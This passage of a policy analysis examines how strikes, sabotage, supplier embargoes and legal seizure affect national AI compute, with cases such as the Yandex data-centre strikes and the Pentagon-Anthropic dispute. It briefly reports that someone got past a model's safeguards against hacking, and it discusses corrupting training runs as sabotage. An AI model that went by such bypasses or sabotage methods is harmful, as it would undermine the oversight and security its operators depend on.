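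Sources differ on whether investors will stay. Combs (2026), in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*, reports that speakers at a forum in June expected the major companies to remain. The Council on Foreign Relations article is more pessimistic, because insurance has become more expensive and no cloud company can promise its customers that the disruption won't recur. The UAE's decisions fit both views, since it is still building data centres, but scattering and burying them presumably costs more than building one big campus.

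### Yandex and the Russian supercomputers

On 8 October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit a data centre belonging to Yandex, Russia's closest counterpart to Google, and over the next three days they hit two more. Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Within another week it also struck sites belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and the social network VKontakte. Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026) reports lasting disruption to banking, ride-hailing and court hearings. Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centres, but not three in four days.

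The harm from strikes depended heavily on where each country stored its data. Ukraine keeps critical data on servers in allied European countries, which limited the harm from Russian strikes, but Russia requires companies to store data inside the country, within range of Ukrainian drones.

Most experts expected repairs in Russia to take months or years. But Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026) reports that Yandex had restored the main functions of all its services by 29 October, three weeks after the first strike. By 10 November it had recovered 97.16 per cent of the data in its cloud. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that the rest is lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform.

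Yandex has restored services, but new equipment to replace what it lost could take up to six months to arrive, according to a Russian newspaper report cited in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026) reports that the company also withdrew its financial forecast for the year.

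On 26 October, Yandex announced that all three of its supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). They were not yet running again, but Yandex intended to keep training language models on them. Early commentary had assumed that Ukraine had destroyed some of Russia's best AI hardware, because the three sites housed all of Yandex's supercomputers.

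Yandex has an obvious interest in saying this, but the claim is believable. A drone can start a fire or cut the power in a very large building without ruining every server in it. If Yandex is right, Ukraine put the chips out of use for weeks or months without destroying them.

Russia would have struggled to replace the supercomputers. They use Nvidia A100s, a model from 2020, and Western sanctions bar Russia from buying even those openly. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, explains in KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* that a buyer must first find a seller who isn't afraid of sanctions, then import the equipment through indirect routes at a high price. Sberbank has been negotiating with Chinese chipmakers instead, but one of its executives says the industry's dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, is an even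 bigger problem than the supply of chips.

### Why a leading AI power is a different case

When the Russian machines entered the Top500 ranking of supercomputers in 2021, they had about 3,800 A100s between them, equal to roughly 1,200 H100s. Russia would need years to replace that much compute. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold in 2026 and the United States keeps receiving 78 per cent of the new chips, the country will add the same amount about every half hour, so a loss of that size would hardly affect it.

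Neither attacker was trying to stop a frontier AI project. The Gulf sites and many of the Russian ones provided ordinary cloud services, which can move to any data centre with room for them. A large training run is much harder to move at short notice, so losing several of the largest American sites at once might disrupt AI research for longer than the Gulf strikes disrupted Amazon's customers.

Amazon and Yandex both had backup plans for isolated failures, and both lost data when an enemy hit several sites within days. Their cases show that an owner with capacity out of the attacker's reach can recover its services long before it repairs its buildings.

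### Sabotage as a deterrent

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that governments use this vulnerability to keep the peace. They called their doctrine Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because the attacker would not survive the retaliation.

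Hendrycks and colleagues start from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. A state that had it alone might gain a decisive strategic advantage, so its rivals would see an attempt to build it as a threat to their survival. They could sabotage the project by hacking or, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would be credible because a large AI project is expensive, exposed and slow to rebuild. No state could then get far ahead alone, and each great power would have to develop AI at a pace the others would tolerate.

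Anyone who seized AI infrastructure to gain a lasting lead would face the same threat. A government that took over every American data centre and announced a crash programme would give China the kind of warning that the doctrine describes.

But the threat deters only if the damage lasts. If the victim could be back on schedule within months, an attacker would be risking war for very little.

### How fast new chips make up for destroyed ones

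A simple formula gives a sense of the delays. Count a country's compute just before the attack as 1, and suppose it was going to grow by a factor of *g* each year. The attacker destroys a fraction *d* of it, and afterwards new chips arrive at a fraction *p* of the planned rate. After *t* years the country has

*C* = 1 − *d* + *p*(*g*^*t* − 1)

where it had planned to have *g*^*t*. Its delay is the time since it would have reached *C* on the original schedule, which is *t* − log *C* / log *g*. The table uses growth of 2.5-fold a year.

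| What the attack does | Delay after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys half the compute | 3 months | 1 month | 2 weeks |
| Destroys 90% | 6 months | 2 months | Under 1 month |
| Destroys 90%, and construction continues at half the planned rate | 14 months | 11 months | 10 months |
| Destroys no installed compute, but cuts chip supply to a tenth | 10 months | 18 months | 24 months |
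| Destroys 90% and cuts chip supply to a tenth | 30 months | 30 months | 30 months |

Even destroying 90 per cent of a country's compute matters little two years later if factories keep delivering chips, because most of its chips would be new by then anyway. Cutting the supply of chips causes no delay on the first day, but the delay grows for as long as the supply stays low.

The formula also shows that a holder of seized chips would gain little from destroying everyone else's. A holder that started with half the world's compute and received no new deliveries would have 20 per cent of the total after one year and 8 per cent after two. If it destroyed all its rivals' chips on the first day, it would have 25 per cent after one year and 9 per cent after two. If world production also fell to a tenth of normal, it would have 77 per cent after one year and 49 per cent after two.

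This arithmetic covers only hardware. A much more detailed model, published in July 2026, also includes better software and AI systems that help with the research. It measures progress in "effective compute", which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so a method that halves the compute needed for a given result doubles effective compute. The model calculates how much later each country would reach two levels of effective compute after an attack, the level needed for AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers and the level needed for superintelligence.

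The baseline combines a forecast of the world's compute with Epoch AI data on each country's share and on how much compute is in large sites. China's share starts at about 14 per cent and falls to 9 per cent by the date of the strike, on the assumption that export controls and action against smuggling become more effective. The software part of the model draws on work by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which assumes that more compute lets researchers and AI systems find better algorithms faster.

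The author then simulated attacks of increasing scope:

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| One strike on 50–90% of a country's compute | New construction soon makes up for most of the loss |
| One strike on chip production alone | The longest delay is nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Both at once | The longest delay is not much greater, but later attacks remain effective |
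| Both, followed by the destruction of 90% of new compute every month | Much longer delays |

An attack on chip production causes less delay the closer the defender is to superintelligence. Years beforehand, most of the chips the defender will need haven't been made, so halting production deprives it of them. By the final months, it already has most of what it needs. In the simulated scenarios, attacks in the last year before superintelligence never delayed it by more than three years.

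An attack would therefore gain the most if it came early, but few leaders would bomb a rival's factories over a technology that might become dangerous years later. Once the danger was plain, an attack would gain them much less.

The attack would also have to be very large. The model's author estimates that a serious attack would have to destroy several dozen targets in a nuclear-armed country. Destroying 90 per cent of American compute may take more, because the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database hold only 44 per cent of the world's compute. (The author expects more compute to accumulate at the largest sites, which would reduce the number of targets.) The author considers a Chinese strike on this scale nearly infeasible, because China's military is less able to operate far from home and the strike would damage China's own supply of chips, some of which come from the same factories as America's.

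### Pooling what survives

The defender can also recover without building anything. Most of a country's compute normally does work unrelated to frontier AI research, so a government with the power to commandeer it could move the surviving chips to the leading project.

Suppose the leading lab uses 15 per cent of its country's compute and devotes half of that to research, or 7.5 per cent of the national total. An attack then destroys nine-tenths of the country's chips. If the government gives the lab 90 per cent of the remaining chips, and the lab uses them only for research, its research compute rises to 9 per cent of the original national total.

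The July 2026 model includes the same 90 per cent transfer and also applies it to later construction. This nearly cancels the effect of a combined strike on data centres and chip production. After an attack on production alone, the leading lab could have more compute for research than it would have had in peacetime. For instance, China might blockade Taiwan to slow American AI, but frighten Washington into a national project that speeds it up.

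This result depends on what the country would have done without the attack. If its government was going to pool its compute anyway, the attack destroys part of that pool and does cause a delay. The reserve is also shrinking as the leading labs take a growing share of the world's compute.

Counting the surviving chips may also overstate how useful they are. An attacker would presumably hit the largest and newest clusters first, leaving older chips in smaller buildings. These could run experiments and AI agents, but would be less suited to a single huge training run. Diverting them would also take computing away from other users, such as the banks, hospitals and shops that now rely on the same cloud companies, although a government at war might accept that disruption for a year or two.

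The main reason for a holder of seized infrastructure not to rely on destroying its rivals' compute is that an attack would push them to pool what they had left.

### How far to trust the model

The model assumes that the victim keeps building at the planned pace, but private investors and insurers might refuse to pay for data centres that an enemy has just shown it can destroy. The third row of the first table shows that if construction ran at half the planned rate, losing 90 per cent of its compute would still set a country back by 11 months two years later, rather than two.

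The Gulf is only a mild test of this assumption, because the UAE government has a strong interest in continuing to build and its largest project had barely begun. A government under attack could replace private money with its own. The biggest American technology companies are spending about 2 per cent of GDP on compute in 2026, while the United States spent well over a third of its output on the Second World War at its height. Shortages of equipment and skilled workers seem more likely to slow reconstruction than a lack of money. Transformers already take years to arrive, and every damaged site would need them at the same time.

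Software progress is more uncertain. The three-year limit holds only if AI systems speed up AI research so much that better algorithms soon make up for the missing chips. The model also assumes that an algorithm which saves half the compute in a small training run saves half in a large one. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some of the most important gains appear only at large scale. If so, a lab that lost its large clusters would find fewer improvements, and the delay would be longer than the model predicts.

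A lab can keep improving its software without its full fleet of chips. Running twice as many experiments doesn't produce twice as many discoveries, so losing the first chips slows its progress least, and each further loss slows it more. Repeated strikes that keep a country's compute near zero therefore achieve much more than a single strike that destroys half of it.

The model also simulates attacks only on compute, but a real attacker might target researchers, power supplies or model weights too. If the grid around the surviving data centres failed for a year, their chips would be idle. Hackers who quietly corrupted training runs could waste months of work, or leave the owner unable to trust its own AI models. The model's results therefore don't set an upper limit on what sabotage could achieve.

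Yandex's experience suggests that the model could also overestimate the delay. It treats the compute at a struck site as destroyed, but if most of the chips survive and the owner can move them, part of the loss is temporary. That would shorten the delay most where new chips are hardest to get, because an owner with no other supply has a strong reason to recover the old ones.

A delay of one to three years could still matter a great deal to a state that feared it was about to lose everything. The author doubts that the time would be used well. The victim would know that its rival was willing to attack, and would probably move its AI projects into hardened sites under military control. An attacker that wanted time for safety research or negotiation would have made both harder.

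### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Most of the published debate is about political will instead of engineering. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction that sabotage will restrain AI development into three claims and puts a rough probability on each. Delaney, who also advised the author of the July model, takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

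| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China would attack, and cost American AI six months or more | About 60% |
| If so, America would give way instead of risking a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that these dynamics slow AI by six months or more. The result is sensitive to small changes. Raising each probability by ten points would give 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten points would give 15 per cent.

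The 25 per cent figure also seems too low for what Delaney says it measures. The second claim already includes a six-month delay, so the first two claims alone imply a 42 per cent chance of that delay. The third claim matters for whether America then stops racing, which is a more demanding outcome than a delay. A threat could also work without an attack, if Washington slowed down because it expected one.

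But 60 per cent may be too high for the second claim. Delaney considers hacking and covert sabotage much more likely than missiles, since a Chinese missile strike on American soil could start a nuclear war. By the arithmetic above, if an attacker destroyed 90 per cent of America's compute, then a year later America would be only six months behind where it would otherwise have been. A few covert operations would have to do as much by other means, such as spoiling training runs or damaging equipment that takes years to replace, and nobody has shown that they could.

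*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, gives several reasons why rivals might never feel desperate enough to attempt sabotage. China was only about six months behind America when the piece appeared in 2025. It could probably steal a leading model, which would keep it in the race at far less risk than an attack. Its nuclear forces might also survive a first strike even if America had much better AI, so China could lose the race without losing its independence.

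*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja in AI Frontiers, argues that the size of a lead today is a poor guide to its size later. Once AI can do AI research without people, the leader might turn a few months' advantage into an overwhelming one. The reply adds that no state would trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Russia, for example, would not feel safe just because America said it meant no harm.

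The disagreement is about how quickly a leader could pull away. If progress stays gradual and the follower can copy it, sabotage is dangerous, and theft would solve the same problem with less risk. If the leader might become unbeatable within a year, the follower has much more reason to strike, but in the July model its attacks are least effective by then.

A rival also has no obvious moment to act, because an AI project grows gradually, one building and one training run at a time, whereas a nuclear launch is a single event. Delaney points out that vague limits can deter too, because a state that doesn't know where the limit lies may stay well short of it, and a rival could start with small acts of sabotage as a warning. That might work between governments that want to avoid war, but it would work less well against a junta or faction that had just seized a country's data centres, because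 such a group might fear losing power at home more than anything China could do to it.

The parties also differ in how long they could keep up an attack. Only a great power could destroy new data centres month after month in another country. A home government could instead refuse permits and order its domestic rivals to shut down. A faction with a few captured sites might damage some others, but its opponents would soon replace the damaged ones.

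### Spreading training over many sites

A defender can make its compute harder to destroy by spreading it across more sites. The usual objection is that after each small step of training, every chip needs the combined updates to the model's weights from all the others.

For a model with a trillion weights, a full set of corrections at two bytes each is roughly two terabytes. Sending it between cities over a one-terabit-per-second link takes about 16 seconds. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange corrections after every step, the chips are idle most of the time.

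Engineers have found ways to exchange them much less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites merge their changes. With one exchange every 500 steps, each 16-second exchange follows 5,000 seconds of work, a loss of 0.3 per cent. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train a model with 10 billion weights using chips on three continents.

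That model was far smaller than a frontier one, and the copies diverge between exchanges, which can make the trained model slightly worse for the same compute. Each site also has to be big enough to train a whole copy by itself, unless it has very fast links to its neighbours. But companies with fast private networks can make exchanges more often. Google had already trained its largest first-generation Gemini model across several data centres in 2023. Later stages of training are even easier to spread out, because much of the work is running copies of the model on practice tasks, and these copies rarely need to communicate.

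*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better algorithms, better chips and distributed training will eventually make large data centres unnecessary for progress beyond today's frontier. That may be true for reaching any fixed level of ability, but a project racing to stay ahead of others would still use as many chips as it could get, though it could spread them across more sites.

Spreading compute across more sites gives an attacker more targets to hit. If a country has its compute in ten equal sites, an attacker can destroy 30 per cent of it by hitting three. If it has a hundred, the attacker must hit thirty to do the same damage, and any sites it misses can carry on from the last merged copy of the model. However, the owner needs more guards, staff, buildings and grid connections, and relies on cables that an enemy could cut.

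Distance matters as much as the number of sites. Amazon had spread its Gulf services over several zones, and Yandex had six data centres, but each had too many sites within range of the same drones. The UAE's plan to scatter its campus around a small country may have the same weakness, which is presumably why it also wants bunkers and air defences. The United States has far more room, and overseas allies that could host some of its compute.

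Dispersal would also complicate a seizure. Seizing a whole scattered training cluster would mean taking dozens of sites at once, and the owner could continue at any it kept. A home government that took over the company by law would get all the sites, and their dispersal would then make it harder for foreign rivals to attack. Chip production is much harder to disperse. Even a country with data centres in a hundred bunkers would depend on a few fabs and packaging plants for the chips in them.

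## Would suppliers cut off a new holder, and could it manage without them?

Chip plants depend on suppliers in half a dozen countries. A new holder can renew its compute only if those companies keep selling to it or it learns to make what they withhold. Suppliers would treat an army, a faction and a lawful government differently. China's experience shows how well a holder might manage without them, because American export controls have restricted its access to leading AI chips since October 2022 and it has spent heavily on making its own.

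### Which country could withhold what

| Country | What it could withhold | What might weaken its resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV machines, their parts and servicing | ASML earned over a third of its 2024 revenue in China |
| Japan | Photoresist, silicon wafers, machines that coat and clean them | Large sales to China, and reliance on Chinese rare earths |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory plants in China |
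| Taiwan | Nearly all leading AI processors, and their packaging | A blockade or an occupation |
| United States | Chip designs, design software, and machines for deposition, etching and inspection | Lost sales, and reliance on Chinese rare earths |

An advanced fab needs nearly everything in the table, so supplies from Japan would be little help to a holder that the Dutch refuse to supply. A holder is less vulnerable to a cutoff where companies in different countries sell the same thing. If South Korea withheld memory, for instance, Micron could still supply some.

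The United States can also make foreign companies refuse to supply a new holder. Under its foreign direct product rule, it can forbid them from selling goods made with American technology, even if the goods never enter America. Almost every advanced fab uses American machines or software, so the rule can cover nearly any AI chip. In 2020 the United States used it to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC complied, although Huawei was its second-largest customer and had provided about a seventh of its revenue.

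### An invading army

Within weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan restricted chip exports to Russia. Russia kept buying ordinary chips through traders in places such as Hong Kong and Turkey, which was possible because chips are easy to resell. But an EUV machine needs years of servicing, which cannot be smuggled in.

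Refusing to service captured machines would be one of the easiest responses for a government that didn't want to fight, so an initial refusal looks very likely. But China is a much more valuable customer than Russia, and a three-year refusal by five governments is much less certain.

Suppliers would find it easier to refuse an occupier who buys little. A militia holding one European data centre would be worth almost nothing to Nvidia as a customer, and selling to it could break sanctions.

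### A faction that nobody recognises

Suppliers would cut off a faction, and doing so would take little political courage. A company like TSMC sells to a legal entity and has to know who is authorised to sign for it. If officers or rebel executives took over a cloud company, its lawful directors and its government would both tell suppliers to stop deliveries. A supplier that delivered anyway might never be paid or end up in court.

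Disputes over who is entitled to act for an owner can last for years. The Bank of England refused to release Venezuela's gold to Nicolás Maduro's government because Britain had recognised a rival as president. The gold stayed at the Bank without anyone having to decide to punish Venezuela.

A faction that also captured the state would have better prospects, since foreign governments often come to deal with whoever runs the country. But they usually take months to do so, and a faction with no new chips would fall behind fastest during that time.

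### A government that takes over compute at home

If the American government lawfully took control of the country's data centres, few foreign suppliers would have both the motive and the means to cut it off. The United States usually organises such embargoes itself, and no other country has an export rule that reaches as far. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all rely on the United States for their defence. ASML also makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, so a Dutch embargo would soon hurt ASML too.

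Suppliers would also have trouble finding other buyers. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no publicly known major concentration of AI chips operating in South Korea. A Korean memory maker that refused American orders could not sell the same memory at home.

Allies would be more likely to build alternatives than to impose an embargo. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, compare access to frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Despite decades of alliance with Washington, Europe built its own system, Galileo, which began offering services only in 2016. If allies reacted the same way over AI, the United States would lose influence over a decade or more, but hardly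 any chips in the first year.

That would change if the takeover looked like a coup, or if Washington used its new power to threaten the allies. China, which sells America many server parts and most of its rare earths, might refuse to supply them regardless of how the takeover looked.

### What American law allows

The president has no general power to seize private property in an emergency. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not take over the steel mills without authority from Congress. Several statutes give part of that authority.

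The best-known US law for compelling suppliers is the Defense Production Act of 1950. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. For AI, that could mean making a cloud company give the government the computing time from its next 100,000 chips. The president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. AI chips would probably qualify. Title III provides for loans, subsidies and purchase commitments to companies, which could pay for new fabs or power supplies.

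The company would still own its machines, though. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

The rest of the Act needs regular renewal too. Most of it was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the government was still steering the Act's money to energy projects three weeks later. That spending doesn't prove that the power to compel orders was in force. Congress has let the Act lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, for ten months in 1990–91 and briefly in late 2025, but revived it both times.

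In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill to renew the Act until 2031 and restrict Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. The restriction is weaker than it sounds, because the president could meet the condition by declaring a national emergency.

Other laws go further but are less certain to apply. The Military Selective Service Act allows the president to take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. Congress wrote it with factories and mines in mind, and a court would have to decide whether a data centre's output counts as "articles or materials". In a war or under threat of one, the Communications Act lets the president take control of facilities for wire communication, which may or may not include AI data centres. Congress could also authorise the government to force a sale of the data centres, but the Constitution would require fair payment,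 and the hyperscalers' fleets have cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

No one has tested these laws on frontier AI. *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (Rough, 2025) calls for "emergency nationalization procedures" for critical computing resources, which suggests that the government had no settled plan for such a takeover.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the American government twice used its powers against Anthropic, and neither time did it take over a machine.

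The first dispute was over a contract. Anthropic let the military use Claude except for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if the company refused.

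The threat raised a legal question that nobody had to answer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, wrote that the answer depended on what the government was demanding, and that the ambiguities could favour either side. Making a company deliver an existing product ahead of other orders is close to the Act's usual purpose, but making it train a new version without its usual restrictions would be a much bigger step.

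Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day the administration apparently dropped the threat, according to Lawfare, and turned to a government-wide ban and a formal finding that Anthropic was a risk to the military's supply chain. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

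Hegseth had made the finding under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and an order forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, and saw no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, according to Fortune (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

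Neither ruling is necessarily final. After the August decision, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case it had lost, and on 20 November Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court probably would. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems, but the rest of the government and Anthropic's private customers can use it.

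Anthropic said that it had no remote "kill switch". The appeals court's majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". By that reasoning, a government that seized a working copy of the weights would still need the developer, or equally skilled people, to keep the model up to date.

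The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that Anthropic's presumed replacement would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same designation. If she is right, the designation could make other companies more obedient even though it failed to change Anthropic's position. Competitors will have noticed Anthropic's loss of business, which the company puts at billions of dollars.

### Eighteen days of controls on a model

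The second dispute was about foreign access to Claude. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

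The government seems to have acted because someone had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the technique had uncovered only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

The legal basis was new. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or code, as a controlled technology. The department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 also held that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which implies that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power. A customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department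 had exceeded its authority.

The controls ended before any court could settle the matter. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored international access to Fable 5 the next day, with tighter safeguards according to Woodward and Rogoyski. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the responsible under secretary, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the measure and did not need to.

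A home government can therefore deny people a frontier model within hours, by letter, without entering a data centre. It has had more trouble making a model serve its purposes. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without restrictions and ended up with no access to it. The export controls did win the government some influence, because Anthropic promised to work with it on standards and future releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). But a company that needs foreign customers has a strong reason to make such promises, and the same pressure would not work as well on engineers ordered to work for a government.

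The letter also gave allies a reason to distrust American models. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski expect repeated coercion to speed up the search for alternatives, but they think few countries could afford to train frontier models of their own.

### How much compute does China have?

China has a large economy, a mature electronics industry and plenty of electricity. If it can't replace the withheld chips quickly, few others could. But estimates of its share of the world's AI compute range from 5 to 18 per cent, because they measure different things:

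| China's share | What the estimate counts |
|---|---|
| Just over 5% | Computing power of chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled ones |
| 8–9% | The same, plus the median estimate of smuggled chips |
| About 10% | Computing power that had ended up in China by 2026, using customs records and including Chinese-made chips |
| About 14% | Starting share in the July 2026 model of attacks on compute |
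| About 18% | Number of chips, whatever their performance |

The lowest figure also leaves out rented chips, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts them under the cloud company that owns them. The figure does include Huawei's chips and the weaker Nvidia and AMD models designed to comply with American rules.

The 14 per cent probably comes from an older Epoch AI survey of large computing clusters, which put China's share at about 15 per cent in spring 2025. That survey covered only a fraction of the world's compute, and American companies have been installing chips faster than Chinese companies since then. Woodward and Rogoyski repeat an estimate that the United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the world's compute. That is closer to the older survey, where America's share of about 75 per cent brings the combined total to about 90, than to the newer customs data, where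 the total is 82.

The best figure for what the Chinese government could command on its own territory is about 10 per cent. The figure for what Chinese developers can use in peacetime would be somewhat higher, because it would include rented chips.

### Chips, memory and the missing machine

China's best AI chips come from Huawei, and the Shanghai company SMIC makes most of the processors. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints the finest patterns in several passes with older machines. Each extra pass takes time and can add defects to the wafer.

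In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, in 2026. Its main chip, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies and has about 80 per cent of an H100's computing power. If every die went into a 910C, Huawei would make 800,000 chips, equal to about 640,000 H100s. At 2.5-fold growth, the world would add some 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so Huawei's plan amounts to about 2 per cent of that.

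Even that may overstate what Huawei can make without outside help. CSIS reported that Huawei had obtained more than two million dies from TSMC through intermediaries before TSMC stopped the deliveries in 2024. Many of the chips Huawei sold as its own contained dies from that stockpile.

Memory may be a tighter limit than processors. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, China's leading maker of ordinary memory, might produce about two million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in 2026. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 250,000 chips, less than a third of Huawei's plan. Huawei would have to get the rest from old stocks, smuggling or its own new memory designs.

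Huawei's published plans put its chips about five years behind Nvidia's. The Ascend 950, due in 2026, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half as many as an H100. The Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027, should match the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. Huawei makes up for some of this gap by linking hundreds of chips into one system. This takes more electricity for the same work, but China can spare electricity more easily than chips.

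Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers. The machine filled almost an entire factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. After ASML's first pre-production EUV machines in 2010, it took about nine years before the technology was used to make chips in large quantities. Chinese engineers may be faster because they know the design works and can study parts from older machines. They still have to make mirrors as good as the German ones, and then build dozens of machines that run reliably day and night.

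### Smuggled and rented chips

A supplier's refusal to sell works only to the extent that the supplier controls its resellers. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggling had given China about as much compute by the end of 2025 as Huawei planned to produce in 2026.

China can get rented compute more easily than smuggled chips, but could also lose it more easily. Chinese companies have mostly been able to rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres legally, though the bill on remote access aims to change that. In a war over Taiwan, cloud companies could close Chinese accounts on the first day, while smuggled chips would keep working. An estimate of what China could do under an embargo should therefore count smuggled chips but not rented ones.

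### What China could withhold in return

China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, lasers and polishing materials. The magnets are used in electric cars, missiles and the motors that move wafers inside chipmaking machines.

In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made with them. Within weeks, Ford had to halt production at a car plant in Chicago because it lacked magnets. In late May, the United States restricted sales of chip design software to China. This was one of the strongest export restrictions it had left to impose. It lifted the restriction about five weeks later, as part of a truce in which China agreed to speed up its rare-earth exports.

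That October, China announced much broader controls, modelled on America's foreign direct product rule. They would have applied to foreign goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value, and required case-by-case approval for materials used in advanced chips. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of the month, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

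The effect on AI infrastructure itself is harder to measure. Rough says Chinese mineral controls have delayed American data centre projects and raised their costs, but gives no figures. Chipmaking uses small quantities of rare earths, so ASML or TSMC could stockpile several years' supply much more cheaply than a carmaker could. China's leverage comes mostly from the harm it can do to other industries, whose owners then press their governments to compromise on chips.

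China's leverage over rare earths will shrink slowly. Japan began looking for other sources after a dispute with China in 2010, but more than a decade later it still bought well over half of its rare earths from China. The American government has taken a large stake in California's Mountain Pass mine and signed a ten-year purchase agreement, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). New refineries and magnet plants will take years to reach full production. Until they do, China can withhold rare earths from countries that refuse to supply it.

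### Have the controls held China back or spurred it on?

*Great Power Antinomies* argues that DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model released in January 2025, shows that chip controls have failed. Either DeepSeek trained it without restricted chips, in which case Chinese developers don't need them, or it used smuggled ones, in which case the controls can be evaded.

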